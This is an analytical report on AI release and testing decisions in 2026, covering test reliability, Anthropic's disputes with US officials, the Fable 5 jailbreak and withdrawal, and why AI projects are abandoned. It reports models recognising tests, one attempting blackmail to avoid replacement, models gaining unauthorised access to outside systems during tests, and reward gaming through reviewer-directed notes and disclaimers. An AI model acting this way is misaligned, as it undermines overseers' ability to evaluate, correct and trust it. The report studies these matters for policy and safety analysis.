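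A company can also release a model to a few users. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some results about option value need modifying when development can be partial instead of all or nothing. Suppose the company in the example releases its system to a small group, with a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. The expected result is −11, about as much as the company would lose by running the test. The release is a reasonable substitute for the test if it reveals flaws equally well. This assumes that harm grows with the number of users, which is plausible for ordinary misuse but much less so for a model that escapes its developer's control, which might take only one user.

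### How good are real tests?

The test's catch rate is given in the example, but nobody knows that rate for the tests that AI companies run on frontier models. One way to estimate it is to build flaws into some models on purpose and count how many the testers find, but planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a company reasons without a measured rate. Anthropic argued that its models probably had no severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. It based this on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of how it had trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It then argued that its safeguards would probably limit the harm if it was wrong. The report qualifies most of its claims with phrases such as "very unlikely" or "somewhat likely"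 rather than percentages.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that alignment training or safeguards had made the models safe. They thought the report was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk.

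In the terms of the example, METR accepted that the chance of disaster was low before testing and doubted that the tests lowered it much further. A decision-maker can reasonably rely on that judgement for the models METR considered. It gives much less support for deploying a more capable successor, because the limits on capability that made disaster unlikely will have weakened, and the decision will have to depend more on the tests.

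The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone deciding from the public report alone would have missed.

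METR (2026) found different weaknesses when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. It agreed that the risk was very low, but doubted that the alignment tests were sensitive enough, as they had missed some minor misaligned behaviour that METR knew about. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet.

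Tests can also become too easy. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. By February 2026 this had happened to Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate research, and the company's conclusion that the risk was very low rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had much wider access to internal data for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. That review agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

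Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, highlighted Anthropic's disclosure of a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse. The company took eleven months to notice the gap.

Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that this awareness may be more common than it believes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, ran a test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. When the institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be real, or the models may have behaved better because they recognised the test, and the attack rate alone is not enough to tell which.

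A test may not be worth running if a flawed system can recognise it even occasionally. Suppose that the flawed system in the invented example always behaves well when it recognises the test. If it recognises the test more than about one time in five, the catch rate falls from 80 per cent to below 64.5 per cent, which is too low to justify the test.

Tests also raise false alarms. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which the same institute criticised tests of whether models scheme, or secretly work against their developers' wishes. Many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, and people often exaggerated the results. In one well-known case, Anthropic's researchers got a model to attempt blackmail after deliberately closing off its other ways to avoid being replaced. They defended the method as a way to show what a model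 might do, which is reasonable, but such a result is weak evidence of how often a model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

In the example, false alarms matter less than missed flaws because abandoning a sound project loses 100, while releasing a flawed one loses 2,000. The test would still be worth running even if it wrongly flagged 44 per cent of sound systems. Anthropic makes a similar trade-off. Amodei said that its filters against biological misuse block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that the company accepts this so that the filters miss very little. But if testers raise too many false alarms, decision-makers may ignore even their correct warnings.

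### When the test itself does harm

A dangerous system may do its damage before anyone has decided to deploy it. If a flawed system in the example has some chance of causing the full loss of 2,000 during testing, testing first loses its advantage over shutting down once that chance reaches 15.5 per cent. (This assumes that a flawed system which passes can do the same damage again after release. If the damage can happen only once, the figure is 19.4 per cent.)

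The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 began during a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar but smaller cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. The company found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed some transcripts that also involved internet access, and the fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

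None of this came close to a catastrophe, and better containment would have prevented it. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic has since stopped running many of its tests that give models internet access, and has added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still need it. This makes testing safer, but testing a model without internet access may reveal less about what it would do with access. A company that can't contain a system well enough to test it safely should pause until it can.

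### If the probabilities are guesses

The most obvious objection to these calculations is that nobody knows the probabilities. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises estimates of AI catastrophe that look precise and empirical but rest on doubtful assumptions. It was written by longtime critics of predictions of environmental disaster, and calls for examining the specific ways in which a catastrophe could happen. It also argues that the high-profile incidents all occurred in tests designed to push models to their limits, and that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. METR's findings on Opus 4.6 partly support this argument, since the misaligned behaviour METR knew of was minor, but it also suspected that more had gone undetected.

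A rough estimate of the chance of a flaw can be enough to make the decision. With the other numbers unchanged, testing first is the best option if that chance is between about 1.2 per cent and 16.3 per cent. Below that range the company should deploy at once, and above it the company should shut down. Two managers who put the chance at 3 per cent and 12 per cent should therefore both choose to test. If their estimates were 1 per cent and 20 per cent, one should choose to deploy and the other to shut down, so they would need to debate the chance of a flaw. Calling the chance "low" doesn't help, because the word could describe a probability above or below 1.2 per cent.

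Another objection is that a large enough loss outweighs everything else in the calculation. If the loss from a flawed system were 1,000,000 instead of 2,000, the test would have to catch more than 99.9 per cent of flaws to be worth running, and nobody could show that a real test does. If the loss is infinite, the method fails because every option with any chance of that loss has the same expected value. That probably includes shutting down, since someone else may build a similar system.

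Some people conclude that the decision-maker should use maximin instead of expected value. Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome is −2,000 for deploying, −2,010 for testing first and 0 for shutting down, so the rule favours shutting down. It would do so even if the test caught 99.99 per cent of flaws. The economist John Harsanyi objected in 1975 that, under this rule, nobody should fly to another city for a better job, because the plane might crash.

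The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a narrower version, based on conditions set out by John Rawls. It applies only if there are no reliable probabilities, if the worst outcome is unacceptable, and if people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The first two conditions plausibly hold for some frontier models. The third is much harder to accept when the possible gains include medical treatments for people who are ill now.

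The precautionary principle is a looser rule with several versions. In the version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Applied to AI, this version allows leaders to pause a project before anyone has proved the danger, and they can still weigh the costs of pausing. Stricter versions require developers to prove that a technology is safe before they use it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strict version, applied consistently, forbids every option, since delay and prohibition carry risks too. Its defenders can reply that a new and irreversible danger deserves more weight than a familiar one. That seems right, but leaders would still have to weigh that danger against the risks of delay and prohibition.

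A workable compromise is to set a ceiling on the chance of catastrophe and compare expected values only among the options that stay below it. Suppose the company in the example refuses to deploy any system with more than a 1 per cent chance of a flaw. One clean test leaves a 2.4 per cent chance, which is too high. A second clean test lowers it to about 0.5 per cent, if the two tests' errors are independent. Whoever sets the ceiling must still use judgment, but can set it before anyone knows which project it will stop.

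### When another test is worth running

The second test would be worth running even without a ceiling. If the company deploys only after two clean results, the plan is worth about 47, compared with 31 for a single test. A third test of the same kind is not worth running, because the company should deploy whatever it shows. After two clean results and then a flag, the chance of a flaw would be about 4.2 per cent, still below the 4.8 per cent at which deployment breaks even.

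These figures hold only if the tests make independent mistakes. If a model can recognise two tests as tests equally easily, both may miss the same flaw, and passing the second gives false reassurance. A different kind of test, or a different team with access to internal evidence, is usually more useful than repeating the same test.

Further testing is the best choice when a feasible test could change the decision, the developer can contain the model in the meantime, and the expected improvement in the decision is worth the resources and delay that testing involves. Decision-makers can check the first condition by writing down in advance which result would lead to release and which would end the project. If nobody can name such a result, or if the only available tests are saturated, more testing just postpones the decision. Staff may also keep using the model internally during the delay, which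 carries its own risks.

A decision-maker in that position should consider whether a better test is likely to be available within a reasonable time. If so, pausing until then keeps open the option to deploy. If not, and the risk is still too high to deploy, there is no value in keeping that option open, and shutting the project down is better than continuing to pay to guard it.

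## What happened when US officials pressed Anthropic in 2026?

In 2026 US officials twice gave Anthropic a short deadline and then acted against it, for opposite reasons. In February the Defense Department cut the company off because it insisted on limits to how the military could use its models. In June the Commerce Department forced two of its models off the market because officials believed the safeguards on one of them did not hold.

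### "All lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin set out the history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By the summer of 2025 the company had a top-secret clearance and a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The agreement allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine kills without a person deciding that it should. Anthropic could not technically enforce these terms or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

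That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put such a clause in every AI services contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing.

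Amodei defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. That is a sound principle for an elected government, and it answers the surveillance argument fairly well, since Congress can tighten the law if it is too weak. It does not answer the reliability argument well, because a contract clause cannot make a product work, and a manufacturer that knows its product fails in some conditions ought to tell the customer.

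On Tuesday 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said nothing about its models being unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk, or might instead obtain Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that the company was a danger and the other that it was indispensable.

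Amodei refused publicly on Thursday. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and called the decision final. Agencies began to comply that day. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

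The written reasons came afterwards. Michael finished a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. Lin found that the memorandum was the government's entire rationale. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He gave no technical explanation, and the government dropped the claim after Anthropic showed that it had no access to a model once the Pentagon was running it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

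Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said that at a December meeting, the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their two lines. Lin described this as an offer to allow exceptions. Michael's objection was still reasonable, because a commander cannot sensibly phone a supplier during a battle. But that was a reason to buy from someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

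### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different statutes, so the company sued in two courts. In March, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the presidential order in her *Preliminary Injunction Order*. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond, and misused a law meant to counter sabotage. The ruling permanently blocked one designation but, as MeriTalk noted, left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

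Lin did not believe officials had feared sabotage. Officials threatened to declare Claude essential a few days before calling it a danger, kept negotiating afterwards, and by April were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its most capable model. This is strong evidence against the reason the Pentagon gave, though it does not show what each official privately thought.

The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other statute, reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the court reasoned that the likely harm was financial and fell on one company, while a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation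 by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that whether the law applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

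Katsas's argument is better than Michael's because it doesn't depend on anyone committing sabotage. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court relied on Anthropic's control over training and possible updates, and on cases in which Claude had reportedly refused government requests. Earlier, the ordinary commercial version had declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic helped to fix the problem. A similar refusal in a war could lead to deaths. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, made a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, saying that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses.

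But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and in California the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Katsas's reasoning would therefore let the Pentagon exclude almost any of these developers, and it doesn't explain well why officials singled out the one that had argued with them in public.

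Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Both rulings stand for now, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department, while other agencies may use it.

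### Four days in June

Relations with the rest of the government had improved in the spring. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos Preview before offering it to selected partners, and Amodei held talks with senior White House officials in April. Then a dispute arose over who was getting access. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The South Korean company named in press accounts said there was no basis for linking it with China.

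The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence from communications, was already pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release. The agency's distrust therefore predated the jailbreak.

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less guarded Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Government testers had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards in the preceding weeks. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

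Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around part of the safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They urged him to tell Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

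At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, Axios reported. On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Amodei spoke to officials several times and argued that the bypass was narrow. Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

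Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter restricting foreign nationals' access arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. In it, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched off both models for everyone.

Bessent had heard about the jailbreak from Jassy, and Amazon had given the administration a report describing it. There is no public sign that Bessent or Lutnick had an independent check of how far the bypass went, or of whether other models could do the same things. The National Security Agency may have known more than it could disclose. Amodei knew how the safeguards had performed in testing, but he had to guess at the government's evidence. That evening, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had reviewed a report it believed, but did not know, was the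 basis for the order.

### Who warned whom, and who refused what?

The two sides have given conflicting accounts of that Friday, mostly through unnamed sources.

| Point in dispute | Accounts from officials or on their side | Accounts from Anthropic or others |
|---|---|---|
| How much warning Anthropic had | Officials spent hours early on Friday asking it to withdraw the model | The government first called at 1 p.m. and allowed 90 minutes |
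| Whether Amodei refused a fix | Officials asked him to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused | The company explained that the finding was minor and that other models could do the same |
| Whether attackers had used the jailbreak | Officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had | The White House never raised Chinese access with the company |
| Why Amazon was testing Fable 5 | A source familiar with Amazon's discussions said the government had asked for feedback | Other sources said only that Jassy raised the finding on a call about another subject |

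Public records don't establish how much warning Anthropic had. If the talks began early on Friday, the company's source was wrong to say the government had given no earlier sign of a security threat, but if the first call came at 1 p.m., officials exaggerated their efforts. The letter arrived almost three hours after the 90 minutes would have run out, so Anthropic had longer to respond than its source's account suggests. Even by the officials' account, though, they issued the order about a day after hearing Jassy's warning.

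The claim that Amodei refused a fix came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and had often criticised Anthropic. Sacks also denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Part of his account fits Anthropic's own statements. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, and it withdrew Fable 5 only after the letter came, so it evidently refused to withdraw it voluntarily.

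Whether Anthropic also refused to repair the flaw depends on what officials asked for. Press accounts after the order said officials had insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Many experts in AI security say that no developer knows how to build those, so Anthropic could not have honestly agreed. If officials wanted Anthropic to block only the technique that Amazon had found, the request was reasonable. Anthropic blocked that technique within three weeks, and it probably could not have trained and tested a good filter in an afternoon.

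Anthropic could have paused the model for the weekend. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. Nobody can check that claim, but a short voluntary pause would have hurt the company far less than the shutdown did and given both sides time to examine the report.

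### Was the order justified?

The government had some good reasons to worry. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and outside researchers had found a flaw in those safeguards within days. On Friday, officials could not know whether the same technique would enable more serious attacks. They had also just learned that Anthropic's list of Mythos users was longer than the one they had approved, which made the company's assurances harder to accept. An official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, which would explain why the order named only Anthropic's.

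Anthropic argued that the finding gave attackers nothing new. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon's researchers. In one instance, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight succeeded.

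Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result. Its statement on the night of the order had mentioned only minor, previously known flaws and left out the working exploit. But others can easily check the result. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the researchers found. She thought the researchers had obtained the kind of help that software defenders need from any AI model. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

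Withdrawing Fable 5 could protect people only from attacks that the remaining models could not help with. If eight of those models could reproduce the most worrying item in the report, the order did very little to reduce the kind of danger that prompted it. The order may have guarded against some further use of the technique that Amazon had not found, but neither side has published evidence of one.

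Anthropic also objected to the procedure. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process set out in statute. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. Anthropic is right about this, at least for the standard that press accounts described. No developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one jailbreak justifies a recall would let officials withdraw any model they chose.

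### What Anthropic gave up

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks ended without agreement on Tuesday. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, Mythos 5 remained restricted to selected US organisations while Anthropic negotiated access for its other partners.

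The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic did not report any change to the underlying model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product somewhat less useful.

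Anthropic made broader promises to give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, and to assign staff to help with the tests. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, show the government its threat intelligence before publishing it, and provide computing power for government research. Some of this continued work the two sides had done for nearly two years.

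*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes Lutnick's letter ending the controls. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. The conditions for restoring access went well beyond the flaw that had led officials to remove it, a flaw Anthropic never conceded was serious.

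The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for judging jailbreaks. Its draft has four measures:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people can find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would have scored low on at least the first two. A scale written by developers may be too lenient on them, but with it Bessent and Amodei could have argued about something more specific than whether the jailbreak was "narrow" or "dangerous".

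### OpenAI's turn

In late June, while Fable 5 was still off the market, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners. A source familiar with the matter said they acted because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

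Commerce Secretary Lutnick discussed the model with Altman and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Altman agreed to the restricted release but told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", and hoped for a wide release a couple of weeks later. OpenAI was already cooperating with officials before the order against Anthropic, and had shown them what the model could do.

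Some of the administration's allies disliked the policy. Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic, but after the request to OpenAI he warned that the country would depart from its strategy of favouring innovation "at our peril". In *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, Axios also reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, holding back an American model hinders attackers less than officials supposed, though it may still give defenders a few weeks to fix vulnerabilities.

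The restriction ended in July, after the Center for AI Standards and Innovation did more testing. OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, and the company announced a public launch two days later. A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model. The official pointed to the executive order of 2 June, which rules out mandatory licensing.

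The denial is legally accurate but hard to accept as an account of what happened. The administration had asked for a restricted release, the commerce secretary had said he wanted the relevant agencies to approve the model, and the wide release followed their tests. Altman had also just seen Lutnick force a competitor's models off the market. A company in that position can legally ignore a White House request, but its managers would have to be very confident that officials would not force its models off the market too. One person familiar with the order against Anthropic had already called the arrangement "a de-facto licensing regime".

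### Deciding in a day

The government's decision to act within a day in June may have been reasonable. Because Fable 5 was a hosted model, the government could restore access as quickly as it had removed it. If the jailbreak had enabled serious attacks, even a few days' delay could have let criminals or foreign spies do lasting damage. An official who could not tell whether it had done so had a defensible reason to suspend access first and investigate afterwards.

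But a temporary stop is useful only if someone quickly finds out whether it was necessary. Anthropic said on the evening of the order that other public models could find the same flaws. The obvious test was to give those models the same tasks, which the Commerce Department's own testing body could probably have done over the weekend. If the claim was true, officials could have restored Anthropic's models by Monday or said what else worried them, but the order lasted eighteen days.

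Much of the harm fell on people outside the talks. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 until it disappeared. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls a country's infrastructure can unplug it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government. That would be a serious loss, since officials learned of the jailbreak only because a company told them.

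The February decision was less excusable. Hegseth had known about Anthropic's restrictions for months, and the government planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months, so officials didn't need an answer by Friday evening. They could have written down the danger, asked Anthropic to respond, and checked whether the company could interfere with a model in use. That check would have disproved the main claim in Michael's memorandum before Hegseth relied on it. But Hegseth had already announced that the decision was final, so officials could do little but defend it.

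The restricted release of GPT-5.6 made better use of a short delay. Government experts tested the model before the public had it, OpenAI's staff were available to answer their questions, and no hospital or business lost a tool it already depended on. But OpenAI still had no published standard to meet, and the White House would not acknowledge that it had made a decision, so another company preparing a similar model could learn very little from the result.

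## When do companies stop their own AI projects?

Most evidence about why organisations abandon AI projects concerns systems far smaller than a frontier model. It still helps show how often they stop because the project is dangerous and how often because it did not work.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, gathered possible reasons for abandoning an AI project from about 160 academic papers, press articles, industry reports and other sources, and sorted the reasons into six categories. They then looked for real cases in the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI, and through an anonymous survey of 28 people who commission, build or oversee AI systems. Of the repository's 2,109 entries in October 2025, 91 described a system that an organisation had abandoned. The survey respondents described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that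 their organisations had continued against the respondents' judgement.

| Reason for abandoning the project | Database (91 cases) | Survey (12 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns, such as bias or surveillance | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or protest from users, staff, experts or the public | 45 or 48 | 6 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 23 or 26 | 11 |
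| Organisational reasons, such as changed priorities or a lost sponsor | 3 or 10 | 8 |
| Lack of money, computing power, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |

A case can have more than one reason. Chappidi and Singh give two different counts for some of the database categories, so the table shows both. Their own survey totals include the five projects that continued, which the table leaves out.

Ethics was a reason in 89 per cent of the database cases but only a quarter of the survey cases. Technical problems contributed to 11 of the 12 survey cases, and a lack of resources to half. The organisational category covers badly scoped projects and products that customers did not want as well as lost sponsors, so the figure of 8 doesn't show how many projects lost a sponsor.

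Much of the difference comes from where the researchers looked. People add a system to the database because it has caused harm or controversy, and 77 of the 91 systems were already in use. Outsiders can see protests and lawsuits, but they seldom see a project's budget. The survey included projects that had ended quietly, but only 12, reported by volunteers the researchers reached through professional networks. Neither source can show how often danger ends AI projects in general. They suggest that unreleased projects mostly end because of problems inside the organisation, while systems in use often end because someone outside objects.

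In an earlier study, Johnson and colleagues examined 40 public cases in which organisations abandoned an algorithm, and described six stages that campaigns against an algorithm commonly go through. Chappidi and Singh point out that most of these systems were already in use and had caused harm or might have caused it. The study is therefore better evidence of how campaigns work than of how often harm is the reason for stopping.

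Johnson and colleagues also found that some abandoned systems were later "reincarnated". Chappidi and Singh found the same pattern, and left many database cases out of their count because the system had come back. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, but kept running them in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue dropped facial analysis from its screening software but kept the software. Many survey respondents expected their organisations to revisit abandoned projects once they had more time or staff.

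Most respondents also said their organisation had no set process for deciding whether to stop a project. Frontier developers do have one, at least on paper, and they have far more money and expertise than most of the organisations surveyed. If they stop a project, danger is more likely to be among the reasons.

### Four stops in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced four major stops between April and September 2026. As far as the public record shows, managers made all four decisions.

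| Decision | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, 7 April | Release to the general public | Internal use and use by chosen partners | Safeguards able to control its most dangerous abilities |
| OpenAI slows training, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, with no end date | Smaller training runs, and work on Astra that met the new security rules | For the largest run, more evidence of alignment and tests of the safeguards |
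| OpenAI halts training after an incident on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, until 1 October | Work with less capable models | A confirmed repair and further attempts by testers to break the system |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | The model's planned October release | Plans to train later models from it | None announced for this model |

### Mythos Preview and Anthropic's quieter interruptions

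Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of how well it hacked software in tests. Staff ran it against roughly a thousand open-source software projects, and it took full control of ten fully patched programs. Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model, had done this once, according to The Decoder. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" and write the code to exploit them (Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026)).

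Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost part of its lead because of the restriction. It probably lost less than it might have, because OpenAI was preparing a similar model and also planned to offer it only to a small group of companies. Anthropic decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and released Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later. Amazon's researchers got around part of those safeguards within days, so Anthropic may have been too lenient in deciding that its own condition was met, though how serious the flaw was is still disputed.

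Anthropic also interrupted its own training work that spring, but did not describe this publicly until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Staff went back to a snapshot from before the model learned these habits and changed the training tasks.

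In April the company stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month. It had been producing new tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks in use as broken or open to cheating by a model, and restored them only after repairing them. Some faulty tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

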